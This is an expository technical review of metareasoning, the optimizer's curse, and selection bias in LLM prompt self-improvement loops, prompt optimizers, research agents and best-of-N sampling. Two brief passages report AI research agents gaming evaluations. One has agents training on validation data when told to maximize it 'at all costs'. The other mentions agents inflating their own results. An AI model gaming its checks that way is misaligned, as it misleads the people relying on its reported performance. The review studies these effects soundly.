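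But outcomes are noisy, so learning from them takes many decisions. Callaway and colleagues instead train a rule for selecting computations, using the agent's highest posterior mean when it stops deliberating as the reward. They note that this reward has the same average as the actual reward and less variance, provided the agent's model is unbiased. If the prior were too wide, the training reward would be too high and the agent would learn to deliberate too much.

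### Simulating results in advance

The VOC formula requires an average over results the agent hasn't seen yet. Simple models have exact formulas for this average, but in others the agent has to estimate it by nested simulation:

1. Draw a possible result of the computation.
2. For each option, draw a number of possible true values consistent with that result, called inner samples, and average them.
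3. Record the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat for many possible results, average the recorded values, and subtract the highest posterior mean now.

Step 3 takes the maximum of several noisy averages, so it introduces the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are always equally good, so that perfect information about them is worth nothing. If the agent uses 25 separate inner samples for each option, each with a standard deviation of 1, the averages have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the three is then too high by 0.17 on average, and the agent overestimates the value of the information by the same amount.

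Drawing more possible results doesn't reduce this bias. With 100 results, the final estimate is 0.17 with a standard deviation of only 0.015, so the agent would be confident that it should keep thinking. To reduce the bias, it needs more inner samples, and when the options are tied, using four times as many only halves the bias. If the agent can evaluate every option on the same random scenarios, the options' estimates share much of the error and the bias is smaller.

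The last term in the formula, the highest current posterior mean, can also be biased if the agent estimates it by simulation. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2018) works out how this affects the estimated value of information. With perfect information, the agent knows every option's value in each simulated scenario, so it needs no inner averages. Only the last term is then biased upward, and because the agent subtracts it, the information looks less valuable than it is. With partial information, both terms are biased upward. These biases have opposite effects on the estimate, so the net direction is uncertain. In practice, the agent can use many more samples for the last term, which it calculates only once. This makes that term's bias small, so the information will usually look too valuable.

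Nested simulation is also slow. Making an ordinary simulation ten times more accurate takes about 100 times as many samples. The same improvement in a nested simulation typically takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, because the agent has to increase both the number of imagined results and the number of inner samples (Hironaka, Giles and colleagues, 2019, *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information*).

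Multilevel Monte Carlo deals with the bias by estimating it in stages. Let $B_M$ be the expected highest average when the agent uses $M$ inner samples per option. The quantity it wants is the limit as $M$ grows, which it can write as

$$B_\infty = B_1 + (B_2 - B_1) + (B_4 - B_2) + (B_8 - B_4) + \cdots$$

The agent estimates each difference, or correction, from a single set of inner samples. It splits the set in half, finds the highest option average in each half, and subtracts the mean of those two numbers from the highest option average in the whole set. Suppose two options average 3 and 1 in one half and 0 and 2 in the other. The halves' highest averages have a mean of 2.5, and both options average 1.5 over the whole set, so the correction is −1. If both halves favor the same option, the correction is zero. As the sets grow, the halves disagree less often, so the agent can estimate the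 later corrections from only a few large sets.

Goda removes the remaining bias by choosing the stage at random and dividing each correction by the probability of choosing its stage. His tests had two options, one worth 0 and the other worth the sum of five unknown quantities. With a large enough sample, his estimators were more accurate than nested simulation for the value of learning one to four of the quantities. Ordinary simulation did better for the value of learning all five, which needs no nesting.

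Hironaka and colleagues apply the multilevel method to a medical problem that closely resembles estimating VOC. Health authorities must choose one of three treatments and can first pay for one of three studies. At the highest accuracy tested, an error of about $0.50 per patient, nested simulation took 35 to 118 times as much computation as the multilevel method. Small errors per patient matter here because the estimates apply to 21,519 patients. The smallest study was worth about $25 per patient, or $538,000 in total, and cost $75,000. A bias of $10 per patient would have added $215,000 to its apparent value, almost three times the study's cost.

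### When one step is too short

The myopic VOC defined by the formula above can also be too low. Suppose one option has a known value of 0.70 and a second succeeds with an unknown probability, with every probability equally likely beforehand. Even a successful trial would raise the second option's posterior mean only from 0.50 to 0.67, so the agent would take the known option whatever the result, and the trial's myopic VOC before costs is zero.

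Two successes would raise the posterior mean to 0.75. This happens one time in three and improves the choice by 0.05, so two trials are worth about 0.017 before accounting for the resources they use.

| Number of trials before deciding | Improvement in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.036 |
| Unlimited | 0.045 |

If each trial reduces the payoff by 0.005, a myopic agent takes the known option immediately. An agent that plans for two trials, but stops if the first fails, runs 1.5 trials on average and ends up 0.009 ahead.

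Taking estimates at face value leads to the opposite mistake here. After one success the raw success rate is 100%, so an agent that trusts that rate would value the first trial at 0.15. If the trial succeeded, the agent would switch to an option worth 0.67 on average and end up worse off than without the trial.

The tornado problem that Callaway and colleagues use has the same structure. Evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20, and the initial chance of serious damage is 10%, so the manager should evacuate unless she learns more. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%, which makes evacuating and staying equally good. A second lowers it to 3.3%, which makes staying better. Running one simulation alone is therefore worth nothing, but running two saves 0.285 on average.

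Hay and colleagues prove that myopic VOC can make an agent stop too early but never too late, provided the agent calculates it exactly. If computing once more and then stopping is better than stopping now, an ideal agent will also continue, because it could follow the same plan. They also prove a partial converse, that the ideal agent stops if the myopic rule would stop now and in every situation the agent could reach by computing further.

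This converse gives a limit on deliberation in the example above. After $n$ trials of the unknown option, the next trial can improve the decision by at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$, where $\lambda$ is the known option's value. Once this falls below the cost $k$ of a trial, it stays below, so an ideal agent never runs more than

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{k} - 3$$

trials. With $\lambda = 0.70$ and $k = 0.005$, the limit is 39.

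### Better approximations

Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule, which evaluates any number of further computations but only on one option at a time. In the example, it would find the value of two trials. In tests with 25 options, it clearly beat the other rules. Reducing the penalty for each computation soon stopped helping the myopic rule, because it quickly reached situations where no single result could change its choice.

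The true benefit of a computation lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information, which are 0 and 0.045 in the 0.70 example. Callaway and colleagues use this fact to estimate VOC as a weighted mixture of the myopic value, the value of perfect information about everything, and the value of perfect information about the options the computation concerns, minus a multiple of the cost. Their method learns the weights by trial and error. They tested it on choices among two to five options, with at most 24 simulations per decision.

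| Rule for selecting computations | Average reward minus computation costs |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 |
| Always deliberate as long as possible | 0.20 |

The mixture is most useful when the blinkered rule doesn't suit the problem. In a planning task where one computation could affect the value of many plans, the mixture scored 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for an extended blinkered rule and 0.307 for the myopic rule.

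When an agent plans several moves ahead, information can be valuable even if it doesn't change the first move. Suppose one route is worth 5, and another leads to two exits, each worth 10 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will take the second route whatever it learns about the exits. Under a common definition of VOC, only changes in the first move count, so looking at one exit has zero value. But if the agent can't look again later, seeing that exit's exact value now would raise the value of the exit it eventually chooses by 0.40 on average.

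Sezener and Dayan show that an agent using the common definition of the value of computation can stop too early, and may never find the best move even with unlimited computation. Their replacement definition counts improvements in later moves. An agent that will be able to inspect a route's exits after taking the route can value it as though it will know more by then. Inspecting the exits now then has no extra value, and the two definitions agree.

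In tests on peg solitaire, a one-player board game, assuming no further computation gave the best results with small budgets. With large budgets, assuming perfect future knowledge worked as well as Thompson sampling and better than the other methods tested.

Errors can build up when an agent looks several computations ahead and each step involves an approximation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) reports that longer horizons led to large accumulated errors and poor performance. An agent may therefore do better to reapply a myopic rule after every step than to rely on a longer forecast built on unreliable predictions.

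### Choosing among computations

An agent usually has many computations to choose from, and it picks the one with the highest estimated value of computation (VOC). The optimizer's curse applies to this choice just as it does to the choice of actions, so the agent tends to overestimate the VOC of the computation it picks, even if its VOC estimates are unbiased.

Suppose ten computations would each improve the decision by 0.10 but use resources worth 0.15, so none is worth performing. If the estimates of their net value have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate averages +0.03, and at least one computation looks worthwhile 82% of the time. If the true values stay the same and the agent estimates them again before each step, with new independent errors, it performs an average of 4.6 useless computations before it stops. With only one computation available,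 it would perform an average of 0.2.

The same noise can end deliberation too early when the agent has few computations to choose from. If the only one available has a net value of +0.05, it looks worthless 16% of the time, and the agent stops the first time this happens. If ten such computations were available, they would almost never all look worthless at once.

Lin's experiments include a case of this overestimation. His agent crosses a windy grid and decides at each step whether to move or to improve its plan. The planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action, and these bounds fall as it computes. The agent assumes that the next fall in each bound will be between zero and the size of the last fall.

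Suppose two actions have bounds of 10, and both bounds last fell by 4. If the agent treats the next falls as independent, it expects each bound to drop to 8 but the lower of the two to drop to 7.33. Thinking then seems to be worth the difference, 0.67, because one bound might fall further than the other. If both bounds fall by the same fraction, they stay equal and thinking is worth nothing. Lin found that the independent version overestimated the value of computation, and that the version with shared falls did better in the main tests.

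The version with shared falls also beat simple rules, such as thinking for a fixed number of steps, at every cost setting on the basic grid. It did worse on a grid where wind blew the agent away from its goal while it was thinking. It performed well in many runs, but in some, noise in the value of computation (VOC) estimates made it think longer and get stuck.

The agent can apply the usual corrections for selection here too, either shrinking its VOC estimates or re-estimating the chosen computation's value with new simulations. Replacing negative estimates with zero, on the grounds that information can't do harm, makes the bias worse. If a free computation is worthless and its estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the replacement makes it look worth 0.02 on average.

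Selection can also affect the design of a rule for choosing computations. Callaway and colleagues tried many sets of weights for their mixture, so the best score was partly due to luck. They retested the five best sets on 5,000 new problems, kept the one that scored highest, and measured its performance on a further set of problems.

Hay and colleagues chose a stopping threshold for a Go program by comparing win rates. With 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64% of games against a program using the usual UCT rule. Each result came from 1,000 games and had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so luck in choosing the threshold could explain only a small part of the lead.

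The exact VOC of inspecting an option depends on the other options, so a fixed score for each option can't represent it. In an example by Hay and colleagues, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. If the known value is 0, the agent should inspect option 1 first. If it is 1, the agent should inspect option 2 first, because it can fall back on the third option if option 2 is worth only 0.25. A rule that scores each option separately, as UCB does, can't change the order of options 1 and 2 when only the third option's value changes.

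### Ending the regress

Estimating VOC also takes computation, so the agent could ask whether the estimate is worth making, and then whether that question is worth answering. Lin shows that finding the best way to divide time between thinking and acting takes longer than solving the original problem, though at most polynomially longer. Setting up the problem may also require running the planner to the end, which is the computation metareasoning was meant to save. Godara and Alemán observe that research on metareasoning typically describes the ideal solution without saying how to compute it.

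In practice, designers stop the regress by choosing the main computations with a rule that itself takes little computation. Callaway and colleagues train their rule in advance. In the tornado problem, the trained rule takes about 1 millisecond to choose a simulation when there are ten cities and 3 milliseconds when there are thirty. The simulations last between 15 minutes and 16 hours, so even if each choice took 3.6 seconds, the manager would lose at most one simulation in a day. Choosing simulations this way led to better evacuation decisions than dividing them equally among the cities.

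Other designs limit what the rule considers. Lin's agent compares only the two most promising actions, so its effort grows in proportion to the number of actions. Tuisov gives an upper bound that can rule out some computations without simulating their results. If losses range from 0 to 1 and depend only on some unknown $Z$, a computation that provides $I$ nats (natural-logarithm units) of information about $Z$ has a myopic value of at most $\sqrt{I/2}$. For example, a computation that provides 0.0002 nats can improve the decision by at most 0.01. However, a computation with a small myopic value, such as the first step down a new branch of a search tree, can still be worthwhile if it makes useful later ones possible.

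Some familiar search rules can rank computations without calculating VOC at all. Suppose a route planner has already found a route of cost $U$, and the best route through an unexplored node $n$ has an unknown cost $X_n$. If exploring the node revealed $X_n$, the expected benefit would be $E[\max(U - X_n, 0)]$. Tuisov assumes that

$$X_n = g(n) + w\,h(n) + \text{error},$$

where $g(n)$ is the known cost of reaching the node, $h(n)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining cost, and $w$ is now a factor that adjusts that estimate. If the error has the same distribution at every node and all explorations cost the same, the node with the lowest $g(n) + w\,h(n)$ has the highest expected benefit. This is the order in which a standard method called weighted A* explores nodes. The argument is only approximate, because exploring one node rarely reveals the best route through it.

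A more careful rule is more likely to be worth using when the main computations are demanding. Callaway and colleagues found that their method helped as long as running the simulations took substantially more computation than choosing among them. Sezener and Dayan likewise caution that calculating the value of computation (VOC) for each step of a tree search may be worthwhile only when the simulations are computationally demanding.

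## Selection bias measured in AI agents that choose among their own candidates

Many AI systems improve their own instructions, code or trained models by generating candidates, scoring each on a set of test items, and keeping the highest scorer. The set is finite, so the scores are noisy and the optimizer's curse applies. Researchers can measure the bias by scoring the chosen candidate again on items that weren't used to choose it.

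### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round the model saw its current instruction and four items it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, using the same items in every round. Under "greedy acceptance", the best new version replaced the current instruction whenever it scored higher.

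They also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items. Their main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. They fixed its hypotheses before the first run. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. In TREC, the models sort questions into 50 types; in Banking77, they sort bank customers' messages into 77 types; and in GSM8K, they solve school math problems. The table gives the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points.

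| Model and task | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain: 16 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but required sixteen times as many evaluations.

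Part of the excess in a single run can come from the items, because a set of 16 may happen to be easy. Hu and Tang removed this part by subtracting the starting instruction's excess. In the second half of the runs, the remaining overestimate averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

### The noise in one round

A new version's measured gain over the current instruction comes only from the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the per-item difference has a variance of 0.1, which is typical of these experiments, the measured gain has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points with 16 items and 2.0 with 256.

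Hu and Tang write the measured gain of candidate $k$ as

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the true gain and $\eta_k$ is the candidate's own error. All four candidates share the error $c$, because each faces the same current instruction on the same items, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If the true gains have standard deviation $s$ and the separate errors have standard deviation $e_\eta$, the best-looking of $K$ candidates is overestimated by an average of

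$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points and half the error variance is shared. The overestimate is then 4.3 points with 16 items and 0.4 with 256.

The loop also rejects the best candidate if its measured gain isn't positive, which makes the bias larger among accepted candidates. If a single candidate is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the error, it looks better only 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high.

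In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were improvements.

They then compared the model's predictions with the 72 replacements that greedy acceptance made in the first round of the main study. With 16 items, the measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. The actual and predicted averages were 3.2 and 3.8 points with 64 items, and 0.1 and 1.3 with 256. The agreement holds only on average. With 16 items, the gains for the smaller model on TREC were too high by 1.9 points, compared with a predicted 5.9, while on Banking77 they were too high by 12.9, compared with a predicted 7.0.

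### When a lucky instruction stays in place

The model assumes fresh items in every round, but the experiments reused them. An instruction accepted because of a lucky score therefore leaves every later candidate with a higher score to beat. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 items right, or 75%. A better version, with a true accuracy of 65%, will probably score lower. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in".

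Luck in the current instruction's score makes it harder for a rewrite to beat, but the effect is smaller when the two give nearly the same answers. The rewrite then shares most of that luck, so the comparison is fairer.

Later replacements fit this account. With 16 items, each replacement's gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the fresh-item model. These overstatements still accumulated across replacements. Hu and Tang stress that they didn't isolate lock-in as the cause.

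Lock-in can also help by keeping out harmful rewrites. In a small test on TREC with 64 items, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every round. Over three runs, the number of times the loop replaced its instruction rose from 16 to 33, the share of harmful replacements rose from 25% to 39%, and the final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and in this test the failures that the model saw when rewriting also came from the selection items.

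### Why stricter acceptance rules didn't help

Hu and Tang tested three alternatives to greedy acceptance. The first, a Bayesian rule, shrinks the measured gains using a prior from earlier runs and accepts the best candidate only if its posterior mean gain and measured gain are both positive. The second, "select-then-confirm", chooses a winner on half the items and accepts it only if it beats the current instruction on the other half. The third accepts a candidate only if its improvement is statistically significant.

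For single decisions on fresh items, the more cautious Bayesian rule did better than the greedy rule. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayesian decision raised it by 0.28. The Bayesian rule accepted a candidate in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule, but the candidates it accepted were harmful about as often as those accepted by the greedy rule.

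Over whole runs with 16 reused items, the Bayesian rule finished an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the Bayesian rule ran from −4.3 to +0.1, so any benefit is likely to be very small. The significance test did much worse on TREC, finishing 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger one.

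Lock-in may explain part of this, since greedy acceptance already replaces the current instruction less often when luck has inflated that instruction's score. The strict rules also rejected valuable early rewrites. In eight runs with the smaller model on TREC, the significance test accepted 2 replacements, while greedy acceptance accepted 22. The Bayesian rule also depends on its prior, and it did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single earlier run.

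### Measuring the gain on unused items

An agent can keep accepting candidates greedily and correct only the gain it reports. Hu and Tang compared several ways of estimating how much better the current instruction was than the starting one after 19 rounds. The table shows each method's average bias in points, followed by its root-mean-square error, which is a typical size for the error in one run.

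| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection scores at face value | 0 | +10.8 / 15.5 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Each accepted gain shrunk | 0 | +0.7 / 10.7 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 / 10.7 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

Scoring both instructions on 64 unused items removes the bias and takes a tenth as many evaluations as the 16-item loop. But the typical error is still 5.7 points, nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. With 256 selection items, the slightly biased selection scores were closer to the truth than an unbiased estimate from 64 new items.

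Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average bias, but it leaves errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points for particular models and tasks. Shrinkage uses only the differences among the candidates in a round, so it cannot detect an error that all the candidates share.

### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same bias in two widely used programs that search for better instructions. GEPA has a language model reflect on failures and revise the instruction, keeps a growing pool of candidates, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions at the start and then searches among them. The validation items serve as the selection set. The table shows average gains in points over five runs, with GEPA stopped after 2,250 evaluations.

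| Optimizer and task | 16 items: validation gain | Held-out gain | 256 items: validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. The noise model predicted only 14.1 and 12.6 points, probably because GEPA also uses validation scores to decide which candidates to develop further. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on them.

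The larger validation set didn't clearly improve GEPA's held-out results. With the same number of evaluations, GEPA built a pool of 91 candidates using 16 validation items but only 9 using 256, so the smaller set allowed a wider search but gave less accurate scores. MIPROv2 had nearly the same pool either way, and on TREC the larger set doubled its held-out gain.

Before testing on new items, a developer can estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, did this for GEPA and for SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model. They took the item-by-item differences between the chosen candidate and the starting prompt, subtracted the average difference, and flipped signs at random to simulate candidates. They simulated as many candidates as the optimizer had tried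 and recorded the best result. The results below, in points, are for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on two sets of questions. The test gains use slightly different scores, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Optimizer and task | Candidates | Validation gain | Median gain from luck alone | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
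| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Only the last gain was larger than chance would usually produce, and only that one clearly carried over to the test. The simulation is a rough guide because it treats candidates as independent, though successive rewrites resemble one another. A large validation gain can also fail to carry over. With another model, SkillOpt raised its selection score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but the test score fell by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues had no simulation of chance gains for that run.

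### Research agents that overfitted little

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result, with validation and held-out results staying close together on all eight datasets tested. Agents based on Claude Opus developed machine learning models for these datasets, which covered tabular data, images, language and other tasks. Each agent repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and saw its validation score, in some cases several hundred times.

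Bertran and colleagues suspected that good training strategies can be described in few words, which would leave little room for quirks of the validation set. To test this, they had another model compress each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, or word fragments, and gave a fresh agent only this prompt and the training data. At 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had reached a new best score, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of that score or beat it. Fresh agents given no prompt did about as well as the first agent's earliest attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information.

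Another experiment used a variant of the ladder mechanism, in which the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. Their held-out results matched or slightly exceeded those of agents that saw exact scores.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance at all costs. Some of these tests also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. The agents trained their models on the validation data, and for 38 of 102 new best scores, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents working from short prompts could not reproduce these gains. This overfitting comes from memorizing the answers rather than from picking a lucky score.

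### Why the two results differ

The size of the selection set explains much of the contrast. Hu and Tang used 16 to 256 items, whereas Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 to 50,000, or 5 million tokens of text for one language task. At 50% accuracy, a score has a standard error of 12.5 points with 16 items, 3.1 with 256 and 0.7 with 5,000. Even if an agent chose among 1,000 equally good models with independent errors, the winner's score on 5,000 validation items would be only about 2.3 points too high.

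The size of the true differences between candidates also varied. A new network architecture or training method can change accuracy greatly, and the success of yes-or-no feedback suggests that the useful differences were large. By contrast, most late rewrites of an instruction were harmful, and on Banking77 some sets of candidates hardly differed. Errors determine more of the choices when true differences are small.

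Short descriptions do not prevent overfitting if the selection set is small. MIPROv2 chose among about 16 instructions, which takes only about four bits to describe, yet with 16 validation items its scores still overstated the gain by 5.5 and 6.6 points. A 32-token limit also guarantees little by itself, because it allows so many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the theorem that Bertran and colleagues use allows an error of about 20 points. The small gaps they observed are stronger evidence than this guarantee.

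Bertran and colleagues cut one validation set to 200 items, but only in runs where the research agents could read the examples, so the effect of size alone is unknown. A direct test would use a small validation set that the agents couldn't read.

### Gaps between validation and test scores

Other research agents show a larger gap between validation and test results, but not all of it comes from choosing the highest-scoring candidate. Agents in earlier studies of Kaggle machine learning competitions would have won medals in 9 to 13% more of their attempts if they had picked their final entries by test score. Longer runs sometimes gave worse results, which researchers attributed to overfitting.

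In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on 30 competitions. When their agent split the data and calculated validation scores itself, its average leaderboard position was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and no better after 72. They then fixed the data split for all candidates, hid the labels and moved scoring outside the agent's control. With these changes, its average position kept improving, from the 72nd percentile to the 76th.

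The paper says this change improved results by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but its results table implies 15.0 and 19.7. Some of the benefit comes from reducing selection noise. If each candidate has its own data split, one can win because its split was lucky, whereas a common split gives all candidates some of the same error. But the change also guarded against faulty scoring code, including a bug that produced perfect scores, and against agents that inflated their own results. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

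Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked for overfitting to the fixed data by selecting the final entry in two ways, using either the scores that had guided the search or scores on data the search had never used. The difference was marginal, and test performance improved throughout with both methods. They conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline, but add that true overfitting could still appear with more computation.

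Choosing by test score would have gained about 4 more percentile points. Part of that difference is due to the optimizer's curse, because the entry with the highest test score usually had some luck on the test, so the real improvement available is probably smaller.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks, giving every agent the same language model and code editor. After 100 steps, they ran each agent's program with the best validation score once on test data. They normalized the improvements so that 1 is the full range of the task's measure. Across agents, the average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, and the average test improvement ranged from 0.132 to 0.193.

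Zou and colleagues ignored the sign of these gaps, so the average does not estimate the optimizer's curse. A program that did better on the test than in validation adds to the average just as an overestimated one does. Two noisy scores would differ even without selection, so the curse could account for all, some or none of the gap. The gap did not correlate significantly with how much a program improved on the test.

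### Choosing the best of N answers

Language models often select among several answers to a single question. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers, a separate reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If the scores were perfect, the system would return a correct answer whenever at least one of the $N$ was correct. When the scores are imperfect, generating more answers can make the final choice worse.

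Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ sampled answers as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Sampling two answers instead of one helps if a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one. For large $N$, the outcome depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. If both are normal, the top score eventually tends to come from the wider distribution as $N$ grows, even if its average is lower.

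Suppose half the answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for incorrect answers have a mean of 0. The table shows how often the top-scoring answer is correct.

| Number of answers | Incorrect scores have standard deviation 1 | Incorrect scores have standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 4 | 73% | 64% |
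| 10 | 83% | 63% |
| 100 | 94% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 21% |

In the last column, an answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being correct, but one that scores 5 has only a 12% chance, because incorrect answers produce most of the extreme scores. The very best result was also a bad sign in the earlier examples of careers and noisy estimates. A system that knew the two distributions would rank answers by their probability of being correct, which here means preferring scores close to 1.8.

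When the correct answers have the higher mean $\mu_c$ but the incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, Yano and colleagues estimate the number of answers, $N^*$, at which the incorrect ones catch up:

$$\ln N^* \approx \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

In the example, $N^*$ is about 7. If the standard deviation of incorrect scores were 1.25 instead of 1.5, $N^*$ would be about 3,000, so a small error in estimating that standard deviation can greatly change the recommended number of answers.

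Even when more answers help, the failure rate falls slowly if the scorer is imperfect. In the middle column of the table, where the spreads are equal, the system still fails 3% of the time with 1,000 answers. With a perfect checker and half the answers correct, each additional answer halves the chance of failure, which is only 0.1% with ten answers.

In practice, a system doesn't know which of its answers are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore fit two overlapping normal distributions to the unlabeled scores, assume the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stop sampling early if the fitted values suggest that more answers would do harm. This relies on telling the two groups apart by their scores alone, which would be difficult in the example above because the distributions overlap so much.
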